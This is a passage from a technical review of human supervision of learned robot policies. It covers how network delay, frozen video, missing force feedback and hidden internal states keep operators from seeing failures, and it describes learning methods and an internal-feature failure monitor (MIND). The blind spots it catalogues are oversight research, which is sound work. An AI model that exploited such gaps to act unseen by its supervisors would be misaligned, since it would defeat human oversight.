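A constant delay is almost impossible to notice while supervising. A supervisor sends no commands while the policy is in control, so they can't do what a driver can, which is move the controls and see how long the robot takes to respond. Without that test, video that is always 600 ms late looks just like live video. Even drivers judge delay poorly. In the guidewire experiment, the median rating of perceived delay was higher at 200 ms than at 300 ms, and median confidence was 6 out of 7 at both. Two participants said they listened to the robot's motors, which they could hear because the robot was in the same room, but an operator in another building could not.

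The delay can also grow without any visible sign. When a vehicle in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) streamed its raw camera feed, frames arrived at the transmitter faster than it could send them, so they queued and reached the operator later and later. A sharp picture can therefore be seriously out of date, and the operator cannot tell unless the station displays the picture's age.

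Jitter is variation in the delay from one moment to the next. If the station displays frames as they arrive, a smoothly moving hand seems to pause and jump, which makes its speed hard to judge. If it holds frames and releases them at a steady rate, the motion looks smooth, but the picture is older. Chen, Fischer and colleagues raised jitter from 1 to 80 ms at an average delay of 200 ms. A standard video-quality score fell by 21.7 points, while participants' median rating stayed near 4 out of 5. Some of that fall may occur because the score pairs sent and received frames in order, so dropped or repeated frames can cause mismatches even if every picture is clear.

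Jitter had no clear effect on completion times in that experiment, but *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work that found people cope better with a small, steady delay than with a highly variable one. The task may again explain the difference, because the guidewire operator, unlike the driver of a moving car, can wait for a late frame.

A low frame rate is easier to notice. At 5 frames per second, a hand moving at 0.5 m/s jumps 10 cm between frames, and a new event can wait up to 200 ms before the camera records it. Very short events may not appear at all. If an event lasts d seconds, the camera takes f frames per second and each exposure is brief, the probability that at least one frame shows the event is

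P = min(1, d × f).

A touch lasting 100 ms has a 50% chance of appearing in video at 5 frames per second and is certain to appear at 10 or more. An operator watching choppy video can tell that the connection is bad, but not what happened between frames. The research Graf reviews suggests a threshold of about 15 frames per second for tasks that require perception and movement. In one of the older experiments, participants were unlikely to complete a placement task at 3 frames per second.

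To save bandwidth, video compression software sends a complete picture only occasionally and sends just the changes in between. If a packet goes missing, the damage can last until the next complete picture. Deng and colleagues sent a complete picture every 15 frames, or every half second. Chen, Fischer and colleagues allowed intervals of up to 60 frames, or two seconds.

Operators notice when packet loss degrades video. In the guidewire experiment, clinicians gave video quality a median rating of 2 out of 5 with 1% packet loss and 1 out of 5 with 5%. All eight called the 5% condition unacceptable, although 28 of 32 attempts succeeded. A supervisor who distrusts the picture can try to stop the robot, but packet loss can also affect the stop command. In simulated manipulation tests in *TEAR* (2026), missing commands could leave the robot acting on old instructions, and severe loss reduced the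 success rate.

A small reduction in bandwidth can severely degrade video. Chen, Fischer and colleagues set their system to produce video at about 30 megabits per second (Mbps). When they reduced the connection from 40 to 30 Mbps, packet loss rose from 0.01% to 4.47% and the median rating of the video fell from 4 to 1. Video then took 87 ms to arrive, while commands still took 17 ms. At 25 Mbps, the video froze so badly in preliminary tests that participants could not complete the task, and the team dropped that condition.

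Whether an operator notices frozen video depends on what the robot was doing when the freeze began. When Deng and colleagues' software could not decode a frame, it showed the last good one again. If the robot was moving, it then seems to stop abruptly, which an attentive operator may notice. If the robot was already standing still, the frozen picture looks normal and does not show a person who reaches into the workspace. Software that fills such gaps with predicted frames can hide the interruption completely. *Multi-Agent Video Prediction* (2026) warns that the predicted video may look smooth but omit vehicles or pedestrians that have just arrived.

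### Mislabeled frames

Delay also causes training data to be mislabeled. Suppose a robot records 10 frames per second and the training method labels the last second before a takeover as bad. If the hazard began 2.5 s before the recorded takeover, it spans 25 frames, but the method labels only the last 10 as bad and the first 15 as acceptable. The policy may then learn that the action that caused the problem was acceptable.

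A longer window causes the opposite error. If the method marks the last three seconds as bad and the operator takes over 1.2 s after the hazard began, it mislabels 18 frames of acceptable behavior. A fixed window like EIL's therefore works well only if operators' delays are fairly consistent. Engineers can correct for the network's share of the delay if the station records when it displayed each frame and when the robot received each command. Correcting for the operator's share is harder because the log does not record when the operator noticed the problem.

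That moment may come well after the behavior started to go wrong. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and the robot was making less progress before takeovers than at other times, probably in part because the instructions told participants to intervene if the robot was unsuccessful or making too little progress. But a stall takes time to recognize, because a robot can also pause briefly while working normally. And a robot that pushes a glass off the table while moving quickly toward its goal would not look stalled.

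Delay can also misalign images and actions in recordings of the takeover. These recordings normally pair each operator action with the image the robot's camera captured when the command arrived. If the picture is delayed by 200 ms and the command by 50 ms, the operator was responding to an image at least 250 ms older than the one recorded with the action. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s covers 12.5 cm in that time. Lv and colleagues list this mismatch among the reasons to reduce delay.

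### Learning from Delayed Interventions

Zhu and colleagues developed Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI) to handle late takeovers. It uses the operator's estimate of each delay to work out which actions led to the takeover, instead of labeling every step in a fixed window as bad.

The method assumes that the expert privately assigns a cost c*(s,a) to each action a in state s. The expert takes over when the total cost over a recent window of w steps exceeds a threshold α:

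Σ c*(s,a) > α

An attentive expert has a low α and takes over after a small mistake. A distracted one has a higher α and lets more errors build up. A single serious error can also exceed the threshold at once. After a takeover, the expert chooses one of four levels to describe how late it was:

| Level of α | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | The policy has made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown |
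| 2 | A crash will follow within 10 steps, or the policy has slowed a lot or missed a clear chance to finish |
| 3 | The run will end in failure without immediate action |
| 4 | The policy has already crashed, or the takeover comes too late to prevent failure |

LfDI then compares segments that ended in a takeover with silent ones. Suppose segment i ended in a takeover at threshold αᵢ, and the expert watched silent segment j with threshold αⱼ. If αᵢ is at least as high as αⱼ, segment i must have the higher total cost:

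cost of i > αᵢ ≥ αⱼ ≥ cost of j

For example, a segment with a takeover at level 3 has a cost above 3, and a silent segment watched at level 2 has a cost of at most 2, so the first has the higher cost. The method cannot rank a segment with a takeover at level 1 against a silent segment watched at level 3, because a cost above 1 could be higher or lower than a cost of at most 3.

From these comparisons, a neural network learns its own estimate of the cost, c(s,a). If Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the estimated totals for two segments, the network's probability that i is worse is

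P(i worse than j) = exp(Cᵢ) / (exp(Cᵢ) + exp(Cⱼ)).

Totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Training raises that probability whenever the comparison rule ranks i as worse. Over many comparisons, the network can learn that an action shortly before a takeover is harmless if it also appears often in silent segments.

The comparisons alone do not constrain the cost well enough, so Zhu and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions and train the network to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise. The policy learns to copy the expert's actions during takeovers and to choose low-cost actions in all recorded states, without having to copy what the robot did during silence.

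Human experts supervised simulated cars in three road settings. A run counted as a failure if the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Setting | LfDI | HG-DAgger | EIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 34% | 85% | 100% |
| Roundabout | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| Intersection | 40% | 45% | 44% |

On the highway, EIL produced the fastest cars, but every run failed. Zhu and colleagues blame the way EIL treats the absence of a takeover, which makes the learned cost too optimistic when takeovers come late. They had tried to choose suitable settings for EIL, and counted a step as approved only if it fell outside a 30-step window before a takeover.

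On the highway, LfDI also had the advantage of extra runs without a supervisor, and it automatically assigned level 4 to those that ended in failure. Without these runs, its failure rate was 50%, a fairer comparison with HG-DAgger's 85%. The improvement at the intersection was small, about one standard deviation, and LfDI completed about as many runs there as HG-DAgger.

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of late takeovers more directly. They used HG-DAgger to train a controller for a simulated humanoid on equally large sets of expert data with different average delays. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. A software expert decided when to take over, because controlling the humanoid was too difficult for people.

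LfDI models late intervention as the operator's tolerance for accumulated error, which is different from network delay. A strict operator may take over at the first visible sign of trouble and report level 1, even though the robot's behavior is much worse by the time the command arrives. Shifting each segment back by the measured network delay might correct this, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it.

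Frozen video creates a more serious problem for the comparison rule. Suppose an operator with a threshold of 1 watches a frozen picture while the robot does something with a true cost of 5. The operator doesn't intervene, so LfDI treats the segment's cost as at most 1 and ranks this dangerous segment as better than one that ended in a takeover for a minor mistake.

The method also depends on how well operators estimate their own lateness. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the levels the experts reported with the thresholds they had asked the experts to follow, the highway failure rate rose from 34% to 58%, which was still lower than with the other methods. All the tests took place in simulation, with no network delay between the expert and the car.

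## Missing force and touch

Even sharp, live video from a good angle does not show how hard a robot is pushing. A person who picks up a glass feels its weight, the pressure of their fingers and when it starts to slip. Most remote operators have to infer this from the picture, so a policy can crush or strain something while the operator is watching.

### Hazards of contact

Several kinds of damage are mainly mechanical, and the behavior that causes them often looks ordinary.

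| Hazard | What happens | What the video shows |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive grip | The fingers squeeze hard enough to crack or bruise the object | A normal grasp |
| Pressing on a person or fixture | The arm keeps pushing after contact | An arm that has stopped next to something |
| Jamming | A drawer or plug catches, and the force rises | A pause |
| Slip before a drop | The grip is barely strong enough for the load | A firmly held object, until it moves |
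| Load on the wrong joint | A weak joint, such as the wrist, carries a load that a stronger one should take | A normal posture |

In many robot arms, the policy commands a position, and the motors push harder the further the arm lags behind it. This makes jamming hard to see. If a drawer sticks while the policy keeps commanding the hand to move inward, the force rises but the hand stays still.

A grip that is about to fail can look normal. Suppose two fingers hold a half-kilogram bottle, which weighs 4.9 newtons (N), and the coefficient of friction is 0.4. If each finger presses with 7 N, friction can support 2 × 0.4 × 7 = 5.6 N, which is enough while the bottle is held still. If the policy then accelerates the bottle upward at 2 m/s², the load rises to 0.5 × (9.8 + 2) = 5.9 N and the bottle slips. Before the slip, the 7 N grip looks the same as a secure 15 N grip.

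### Force feedback and tactile feedback

Force feedback conveys the load on the robot's arm or tool, usually through motors that push back against the operator's hand. Tactile feedback conveys details of the contact, such as where the fingers touch, whether the object is starting to slip and how rough it is, often through vibration or small actuators against the operator's skin.

An operator can have force feedback and still lack touch. When two fingers squeeze a glass, their forces point in opposite directions and cancel out, so a force sensor in the robot's wrist registers the weight of the glass but not the squeeze. The da Vinci 5 surgical robot measures forces at the tips of its instruments, but its readings also leave out grasping force, as Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues (2025) note in *Force in robotic thoracic surgery*.

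Some newer systems do measure contact at the fingers. The robot hand in *ViHaTeleop* (2026) has tactile sensors on its thumb and two fingers, and the system's test tasks include picking up an egg and fitting a peg into a hole. Cheaper stations often provide neither force nor touch feedback. *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* (2025) added force feedback to GELLO, a low-cost arm that the operator moves by hand to control a robot. GELLO's designers had tried this, but the motors disconnected because of limits on torque or power. The later team used a stronger power supply and scaled the force down, so its operators felt only a fraction of the real load.

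### How stiffness hides force

A surface with stiffness k moves by F/k when a robot pushes on it with force F. If the video shows s pixels per millimeter, the change in the image is

change = s × F / k.

The camera in the earlier examples, with a focal length of 600 pixels, has a resolution of 0.6 pixels per millimeter at a distance of 1 m. A push of 40 N, roughly the weight of a 4 kg bag, moves a surface with a stiffness of 20 N/mm by 2 mm. In the image, the surface moves by 1.2 pixels, which an operator is unlikely to notice.

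| Stiffness | Movement under 40 N | Change in the image | Force needed for a 3-pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 N/mm (soft) | 40 mm | 24 pixels | 5 N |
| 20 N/mm | 2 mm | 1.2 pixels | 100 N |
| 200 N/mm (rigid) | 0.2 mm | 0.12 pixels | 1,000 N |

These figures are for a surface that moves across the picture. If the robot pushes the surface straight away from the camera, the change is even smaller. A gripper 10 cm wide that moves back 2 mm with the surface looks only about 0.12 pixels narrower in the picture.

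An operator can therefore judge force fairly well when a robot presses on a sponge, but hardly at all when it presses on a glass, a plug or a door frame. Pressing on a person is somewhere in between. The operator may see flesh give way at first, but a hand trapped against a worktop soon can't compress much further, and a sleeve can hide the dent. The operator may also see the arm stop or the table shift, and can then tell that the robot is touching something but not how hard it is pressing.

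### The Centauro plug task

*Remote Mobile Manipulation with the Centauro Robot* (Klamt, Schwarz and colleagues, 2019) describes a dated but well-documented case in which operators controlled a robot they could not see directly. Centauro has four wheeled legs and two arms. To move the arms, operators could use either an exoskeleton, which reproduced forces measured at the robot's wrists, or a "6D mouse", which controls movement and rotation in all directions but gives no force feedback.

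In one task, operators using the mouse succeeded in all three attempts to insert a 230-volt electrical plug. After the third, excessive force broke a plastic part in the robot's wrist. Klamt and colleagues write that the operators had slightly misjudged the situation and had too little force feedback. The robot had force sensors in its wrists, but the mouse could not pass their readings on to the operators. The results still list three successes out of three, and in a training set labeled by task success, the run that broke the robot would be labeled as a good one.

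Even with force feedback from the exoskeleton, only one of five attempts at the task succeeded, because the operator's wrist was in awkward positions and the control was too imprecise. But the feedback did help operators feel when a valve would turn no further, while those using the mouse to open a door found it hard to tell when the handle had reached its stop. In another task, operators repeatedly confirmed by eye that a screwdriver was aligned with a screw, but the tip then slipped off.

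A single broken wrist is only anecdotal evidence, and Klamt and colleagues were testing a whole system rather than comparing feedback conditions. The same type of controller is still in use, though. In the user study by Smith and colleagues, novices used one, a SpaceMouse, to correct a learned policy.

### Surgical trials

Robotic surgery has produced the largest set of controlled comparisons between working with and without haptic feedback, all with people driving the instruments. *The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators* (Bergholz, Ferle and Weber, 2023) combined 56 studies with 768 participants. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. Feedback reduced average force (g = 0.83) and peak force (g = 0.69), and improved accuracy (g = 1.50). If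 the results follow a bell curve, a g of 0.83 means that about 80% of the forces measured with feedback were below the average without it.

The effect on force varied widely:

| Group of studies | Reduction in force (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.83 | 0.66 to 1.01 |
| Participants without surgical training | 0.98 | 0.65 to 1.31 |
| Experienced surgeons | 0.15 | −0.18 to 0.47 |
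| Steering catheters | 1.72 | 0.95 to 2.50 |
| Cutting tissue | 0.16 | −0.23 to 0.55 |
| Feedback that pushes the hand back | 0.96 | 0.75 to 1.18 |
| Feedback on the skin of the fingertips | 0.36 | 0.11 to 0.61 |

The last two rows matter for supervision. A controller that pushes the driver's hand back would reduce force even if the driver learned nothing from it. Feedback on the skin mostly provides information, and its effect was less than half as large. A supervisor who is not moving the instruments cannot benefit from the resistance, so the smaller figure may be a better guide to how much the information helps. The comparison is rough because the numbers come from different studies with different tasks.

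Information about force has some effect by itself. *Effects of Wrist-Worn Haptic Feedback on Force Accuracy and Task Speed* (2025) tested a device worn on the wrist, away from the fingers on the controls. People operating a surgical robot pressed less hard on the tissue and came closer to target forces when they wore it, but they were not consistently more efficient.

Error counts and completion times may not reveal which runs used less force. In the randomized trial *Impact of haptic feedback on applied intracorporeal forces*, novices drove a surgical robot with and without force feedback. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*, a review, describes the task as drawing a circle on paper with as little force as possible. It reports that the median of the novices' maximum forces was 6.43 N without feedback and 3.57 N with it. Error rates and completion times did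 not differ significantly.

The effect on grip can be larger. Ueda, Miyahara and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of a pneumatic surgical robot with haptic feedback function*, had six people move grains of puffed rice with a surgical robot called Saroa. Their grip force averaged 2.14 N without feedback and 0.63 N with it. Kneuertz and colleagues cite an experiment on dogs in which grips above 2 N with the same type of robot damaged lung and liver more than other organs. Puffed rice is not lung tissue, but the comparison shows that a difference in grip the operator can't feel can be large enough to matter.

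Recent data from real operations suggest the same, but with weaker controls. Kneuertz and colleagues, some of whom work for the da Vinci's manufacturer, analyzed 444 chest operations by 73 surgeons, most of them very experienced. The median force was 1.79 N with feedback off and 1.32 N at the highest setting. The surgeons chose the settings themselves, so the gentler operations may have differed in other ways.

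*Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology* (Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama, 2026) examined 13 rectal cancer operations by one expert. For the forceps that pulled tissue taut, the median peak force was 36.19 N with feedback off, 18.82 N at the low setting and 10.06 N at medium. Average force hardly changed, which suggests that feedback mainly prevented brief spikes. The three operations without feedback came first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The forceps data also cover more time with feedback off (about 4,900 seconds per operation) than at medium (about 1,500), and a longer recording has more chances to include a high peak. The low setting, with about 4,200 seconds per operation, gives a fairer comparison.

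### Trials with robot hands

Studies of general-purpose robot hands are smaller, and they also test people who are controlling the robot. In *Glovity* (2025), participants turned pages with a robot hand, with and without force and torque feedback. Without feedback, they struggled to tell by sight whether the fingertip was pressing firmly enough, and they more often overcompensated by pressing too hard.

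*Now You Feel It, Now You See Me* (2026) tested force information that people could see instead of feel. Fifteen participants each moved a paper cup three times without a force display, three times with a heatmap of the forces and three times with arrows.

| Force display | Successes | Drops | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 45 | 18 | 20 |
| Heatmap | 14 of 45 | 15 | 16 |
| Arrows | 16 of 45 | 23 | 6 |

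The arrows more than doubled the number of successes, but drops also increased. This pattern would fit if the arrows led people to grip more lightly, so that they crushed fewer cups but dropped more. Knowing the force is not much use to operators unless they also know how much force the task needs.

*DexTeleop-0* (2026) found a similar trade-off with software that automatically adjusts a robot's fingers during contact. When novices used it to insert a peg, average thumb force was lower (3.57 N, against 3.86 N in the comparison condition), but they succeeded less often. A supervisor who saw only a low force reading could mistake a grip that was too weak for a careful one.

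Force feedback can also make contact steadier. Li and colleagues, who used pedal resistance to warn drivers of obstacles, also sent forces from the robot's arms back to the operator's arms. In a wiping task with a moving base, this reduced variation in the arms' torque, which suggests more even pressure on the surface.

### What experts can judge by eye

Surgeons used robots successfully for years without force feedback, so people can evidently learn to compensate. *Visual Measurement of Suture Strain for Robotic Surgery* argues that experienced surgeons can deduce force from how far tissue bends, but adds that robotic surgery was limited to operations in which surgeons could compensate by sight. The robots' good record therefore partly reflects the choice of operations, whereas a household robot has to handle whatever objects are in the home.

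*Visual cues of soft-tissue behaviour in minimal-invasive and robotic surgery* (Trute, Alijani and Erden, 2024) describes the visual cues surgeons use. A gripped bowel turns paler as the instrument cuts off its blood flow. Round reflections on wet tissue become a sharp white line along the edge when the tissue stretches. The review also cites studies in which the lack of touch neither worsened surgeons' performance nor led to more injuries.

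Software can also pick up some of this information. *Vision-based estimation of manipulation forces by deep learning of laparoscopic surgical images* trained a model on images of pig kidneys paired with force measurements. The model detected excessive force effectively when the researchers limited it to the area around the forceps' tips. This result fits the stiffness calculation because kidneys are soft.

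Direct tests show that experts do better than novices but are far from reliable. *Visualisation ergonomics and robotic surgery* describes a test in which 25 surgeons without touch feedback had to find a metal clip in one of four quadrants of a membrane. Of the experts, 67% chose the right quadrant, compared with 37% of the others and the 25% expected by chance. If those who didn't know guessed at random, about 56% of the experts and 16% of the others could tell where the clip was.

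The analysis by Bergholz and colleagues found that feedback had no significant effect on the force experts used, which also supports the view that they compensate for its absence. But that result comes from ten sets of measurements, and its confidence interval includes a moderate benefit. The experienced da Vinci surgeons did use less force at higher feedback settings, though the settings were not randomly assigned.

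Judging force by sight fails under fairly specific conditions. Nishi and colleagues warn about rigid tissue and instruments outside the camera's view. Kneuertz and colleagues say that steady forces, and forces on tissue already under tension, are harder to see. Trute and colleagues point out that the tool hides the point of contact, and suggest that a squeeze is harder to judge than a sideways pull. A robot holding a glass in a closed hand has several of these problems, because the glass is rigid, the force is steady and the fingers cover the contact.

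*Visual Haptic Feedback for Training of Robotic Suturing* notes that the skill also takes considerable practice. A surgeon learns how a limited range of tissues behaves, but a supervisor may see a ceramic cup and then a plastic one that looks the same. A force that dents the plastic cup can be harmless to the ceramic one.

Sound provides some clues, since a straining motor may change pitch and a cracking object is often audible. These clues help only if the station transmits sound and the operator can hear it over other noise. Even then, a steady push may be quiet. The surgical tests measured what experts can tell by eye, so they don't show how much sound would add.

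### Watching a policy instead of driving

The feedback trials described so far all tested people who were driving a robot. A supervisor watching the same video may have less information.

A driver who moves the controller 5 cm forward and sees the gripper move only 2 cm can infer resistance without feeling it. When a policy's gripper stops, a supervisor who doesn't see the policy's command can't make that comparison. The gripper may have reached its target, paused normally or jammed against a cupboard. Force feedback designed for driving may not help, because the supervisor may have put the controller down, or the station may send forces to it only during a takeover.

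Remote surgical mentoring, in which a mentor watches another surgeon operate the robot and gives advice without holding the controls, comes closest to this situation. *International Telepresence‐Assisted Robotic Colorectal Surgery Using the da Vinci 5 System* calls the problem a "loss of haptic context". In patients with obesity, thicker tissue requires a harder pull, so the mentor cannot rely on the usual visual cues. The team gave the mentor a display of the measured force, which the mentor used to suggest changes such as moving the grip or briefly releasing the tension. The paper describes practice rather than a trial. The mentor could also talk to the surgeon about what they were trying to do, whereas a supervisor usually gets no such explanation from a policy.

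Touch might also help a supervisor respond faster. *Remote Surfaces at Your Fingertips* (2026) compared tactile and visual cues for signaling force to 21 people using a touchscreen. They responded to the tactile cue in 395 ms on average and to the visual cue in 467 ms, although they followed a path no more accurately with the tactile cue. A robot hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 3.6 cm in the 72 ms between those response times. The participants knew that a cue was coming, whereas a supervisor may wait hours for one.

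Supervisors' confidence is a poor substitute for a measurement. Smith and colleagues had their novice supervisors rate how well they knew when the robot needed correcting. Supervisors can base such a rating only on the information they received, so one who never saw an excessive force might still give a high rating.

An operator who takes over with an ordinary VR controller still can't feel the load, and may grip or push harder to be safe. Trute and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants with anesthetized hands could still handle objects without letting them slip, but gripped them harder. In human-gated learning, an operator who does the same records the excessive grip as the correct action.

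## Hidden internal states of the robot and its policy

Contact force is only one of the things that can go wrong inside a robot without showing in the video. Three parts of the system have states that matter for safety and that operators usually can't see:

- The machine has a load on each joint, a temperature in each motor and a position error, which is the gap between where the arm should be and where it is.
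- The controller is the software between the policy and the motors. Its active mode sets how stiffly the arm follows commands, and its authority setting determines whose commands it follows.
- The policy has a target, a plan for its next few actions and some degree of uncertainty about both.

Engineers can often look up the states of the machine and the controller in the robot's log afterwards. The policy's state is a pattern of numbers inside a neural network, which engineers can recover only if someone saved it or if they can rerun the same version of the policy on the recorded inputs.

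### Heat and tension in a motionless arm

A motor can overheat while the arm stands still. Holding a 2 kg pan 60 cm from the shoulder takes a torque of 2 × 9.8 × 0.6 ≈ 11.8 newton-metres, not counting the weight of the arm. The heat a motor produces grows roughly with the square of the torque, so this pose produces four times as much heat as holding the pan at 30 cm. Suppose the room is at 25 °C and the shoulder motor's temperature after t minutes is

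T = 25 + 100 × (1 − e^(−t/10)).

A protection circuit that cuts the power at 100 °C would trip after about 14 minutes. Until then, the video shows an arm holding a pan. If the joint has no brake, the arm drops when the power cuts out, and in free fall it covers 50 cm in about a third of a second.

Position error can store energy in an arm that seems to be at rest. Suppose the controller pulls the hand toward its target like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. The hand catches on the edge of a drawer while the target moves another 5 cm, so the controller pulls with 50 N. If the edge gives way, a hand and forearm with an effective mass of 2 kg cover those 5 cm in about 70 ms, or about two frames of ordinary video, and reach 1.1 m/s, ignoring friction and damping. An operator who could see the position error would have been able to respond while the hand was still stuck.

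Joint load can also build up unseen until a part breaks, as the Centauro robot's wrist did.

### Control modes and authority

A robot arm can move identically through free air in stiff and compliant modes, but it pushes much harder in stiff mode when something blocks it. If a person's hand stops the arm 3 cm short of its commanded position, a stiffness of 5,000 N/m produces a push of 150 N, while a stiffness of 200 N/m produces 6 N. An operator who believes the arm is in compliant mode has no reason to interrupt a movement that will pass close to someone.

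Confusion about whether the operator or the policy controls the robot can be just as dangerous. Suppose an operator takes over to move a kettle away from a child, then lets go of the takeover button to get a better hold on the controller. The operator expects the arm to wait, but the station has returned control to the policy, which resumes carrying the kettle to a cup beside the child. If the cup is 30 cm away and the hand moves at 0.5 m/s, the kettle arrives in 0.6 s, sooner than the 1.05 s a takeover command took to reach the robot in the earlier delay example.

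Some systems also change what controls the robot without involving the operator. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RESETTLE*, describe a recovery program that takes control from a policy for a single action when it detects trouble, then returns control to the policy. In 10,030 simulated runs, the program acted at least once in 27% of runs and supplied 2.7% of all actions. When the robot started from an altered position, the program supplied 12.6% of actions. The published image sequences from the real robot do not mark which actions came from the program, so Chen and colleagues discuss only the combined behavior. A supervisor watching the video would also have difficulty telling the program's actions from the policy's. If a training method then treats the supervisor's silence as approval of the policy, it credits the policy with the recovery program's actions.

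### What the policy will do next

Many current policies plan a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, instead of one action at a time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the policy predicts the next h actions, the robot executes the first k, and the policy plans again. One policy that Chen and colleagues tested plans 32 actions and executes five. The operator sees only the executed actions, after a delay.

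An operator who can't see which object a robot is targeting may have too little time to stop a mistake. Suppose a robot has to clear away an empty mug that stands beside a full one, and the paths to the two mugs separate only in the last 15 cm. At 0.3 m/s, the hand covers that distance in half a second. Even if the network selected the full mug several seconds earlier, the operator can't tell until it is too late to stop the hand.

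The next planned action can also be a hazard. A robot hand carrying a glass across a table looks normal even if its next command is to open the fingers 10 cm too high. The glass would hit the table 0.14 s after they opened.

Teleoperators can't easily see a policy's uncertainty because the robot carries out only one plan at a time. Many policies generate actions from random noise, so the same image can lead to one plan that passes a vase on the left and another that passes it on the right. Either plan looks smooth and deliberate. If the policy switches between them each time it replans, the hand may head for the middle of the vase. Agia notes that such conflicting plans can cause collisions, and that failures can come abruptly and without clear warning.

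### Predicting the robot

An operator who waits for the robot to do something wrong may be too late, so takeovers often depend on a prediction of what it will do. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, built this into a model of when people intervene. They assume that the operator has to decide without seeing the robot's next action. If the operator would take action a in state s, the probability of a takeover is

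P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s,a) − E[Q(s,a′)] − c).

Here a higher Q means a better action, whereas in EIL lower was better. The action a′ is what the operator expects the robot to do, and E averages over the possibilities the operator has in mind. The constant c represents the effort of taking over. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, so 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 98% and −2 gives 2%. This is called a probit model.

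Korkmaz and Bıyık describe a robot moving quickly toward a jar at the edge of a countertop. People are more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. Suppose that steering around the jar has a value of 0, hitting a glass jar has a value of −4, hitting a plastic one has a value of −0.5, and c is 2.

| Jar | Chance of a collision, as the operator sees it | Expected value of the robot's action | Probability of a takeover |
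|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 80% | −3.2 | 88% |
| Plastic | 80% | −0.4 | 5% |
| Glass | 5% | −0.2 | 4% |

The formula does not include the robot's real plan. If an operator thinks the robot has only a 5% chance of hitting a glass jar, the operator will probably do nothing, even if the robot is certain to hit it. An operator who knew the plan would take over with a probability of 98%. In the log, the first operator's failure to intervene looks the same as that of an operator who correctly expected a harmless bump against plastic.

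Experience can give operators wrong expectations. Someone who has watched an arm steer around a jar fifty times has good reason to expect it to do so again, but in human-gated learning, each training round replaces the policy that the operator has learned to predict. In a study with ten participants, Korkmaz and Bıyık first showed everyone three runs of the initial policy. In the part with several rounds of training, they also showed participants the retrained policy after each round. An operator whose robots receive a new policy overnight may get no such preview.

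MILE uses this rule to learn from the steps where the operator does not intervene. It trains one network as the policy and another to model what the operator expects from the robot. The robot does not know Q, so Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the operator chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^Q. They can then replace differences in Q with differences in the policy's log probabilities. In training, a step without an intervention is evidence that the operator's preferred action was not much better than the one they expected from the robot. On a real arm fitting an octagonal block into a box, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each.

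The model also predicted participants' takeovers better than an ordinary neural network, and better than always predicting silence, which would have been right for about 60 to 70% of the steps. But these results provide little evidence about operators who badly misjudge the robot. In the simulated experiments, the operator's expectations came from a network trained on 100 runs of the robot's own policy, so they were fairly accurate by design. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume accurate expectations and leave the effect of wrong ones to future work. Their rule also considers only the current moment, whereas people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. The link between takeovers and slow progress in *Q-OIL* contradicts the assumptions of earlier models.

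### Reading features inside a policy

If the operator has to guess what the policy will do, one option is to look inside the network. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* presents a method called MIND, which the team tested on several policies. One of them was π0.5, which combines a two-billion-parameter network for images and language with a smaller network that produces actions. On the physical robot, the best monitors used the image-and-language network and worked as follows:

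1. Record. Each layer of the network represents each patch of the camera image and each word of the instruction as a list of 2,048 numbers. MIND records these lists at one layer. A single number has no clear meaning because the network spreads each piece of information over many of them.
2. Separate. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rebuilds each list x from a dictionary of 8,192 patterns, or features, using as few as it can. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ, where x̂ is the rebuilt list, αᵢ is the strength of feature i and λ sets how strongly to discourage using many features. In a task with a pot and a stove, about 39 features were active at a time.
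3. Name. MIND compares each feature with a fixed set of concepts, such as "object grasped" or "hand closing next". A feature gets a name if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active. The name then has to pass the same test on new attempts.
4. Score. For each named feature, the monitor tracks whether it is active, how often it has been active over three recent periods and how often it switches on and off. A formula fitted to earlier successes and failures turns these numbers into a failure score. The alarm goes off when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

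The features can distinguish faults that look identical. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, a viewer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. If the "closing next" feature is active while the "gripper near bowl" feature is not, MIND reports that the gripper closed too early.

The network also holds information about the next action before the robot moves. On new attempts, a simple classifier read the next action from π0.5's internal state with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 before the action network had run. AUROC is the probability that a random case from one group scores higher than a random case from the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

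### Results on a physical robot

In the stove task, an arm with a five-fingered hand had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. It failed in 11 of 19 attempts, always with the lid. The best monitor caught eight of the 11 failures and raised one false alarm in the eight successful attempts. Its alarm came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. The operator usually stopped the arm about two seconds after an attempt began to fail, so the alarm came roughly when the failure began.

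The other results were much weaker. In a second task, stacking two cups inside a third, the robot failed in 14 of 22 attempts.

| Task | Monitor | AUROC (95% interval) | False alarms in 8 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | Main, named features | 0.70 (0.44 to 0.95) | 1 |
| Stove | Main, all of the layer's numbers | 0.74 (0.45 to 0.93) | 1 |
| Stove | Best variant | 0.84 (0.64 to 1.00) | 1 |
| Cups | Main, named features | 0.60 (0.33 to 0.86) | 0 |
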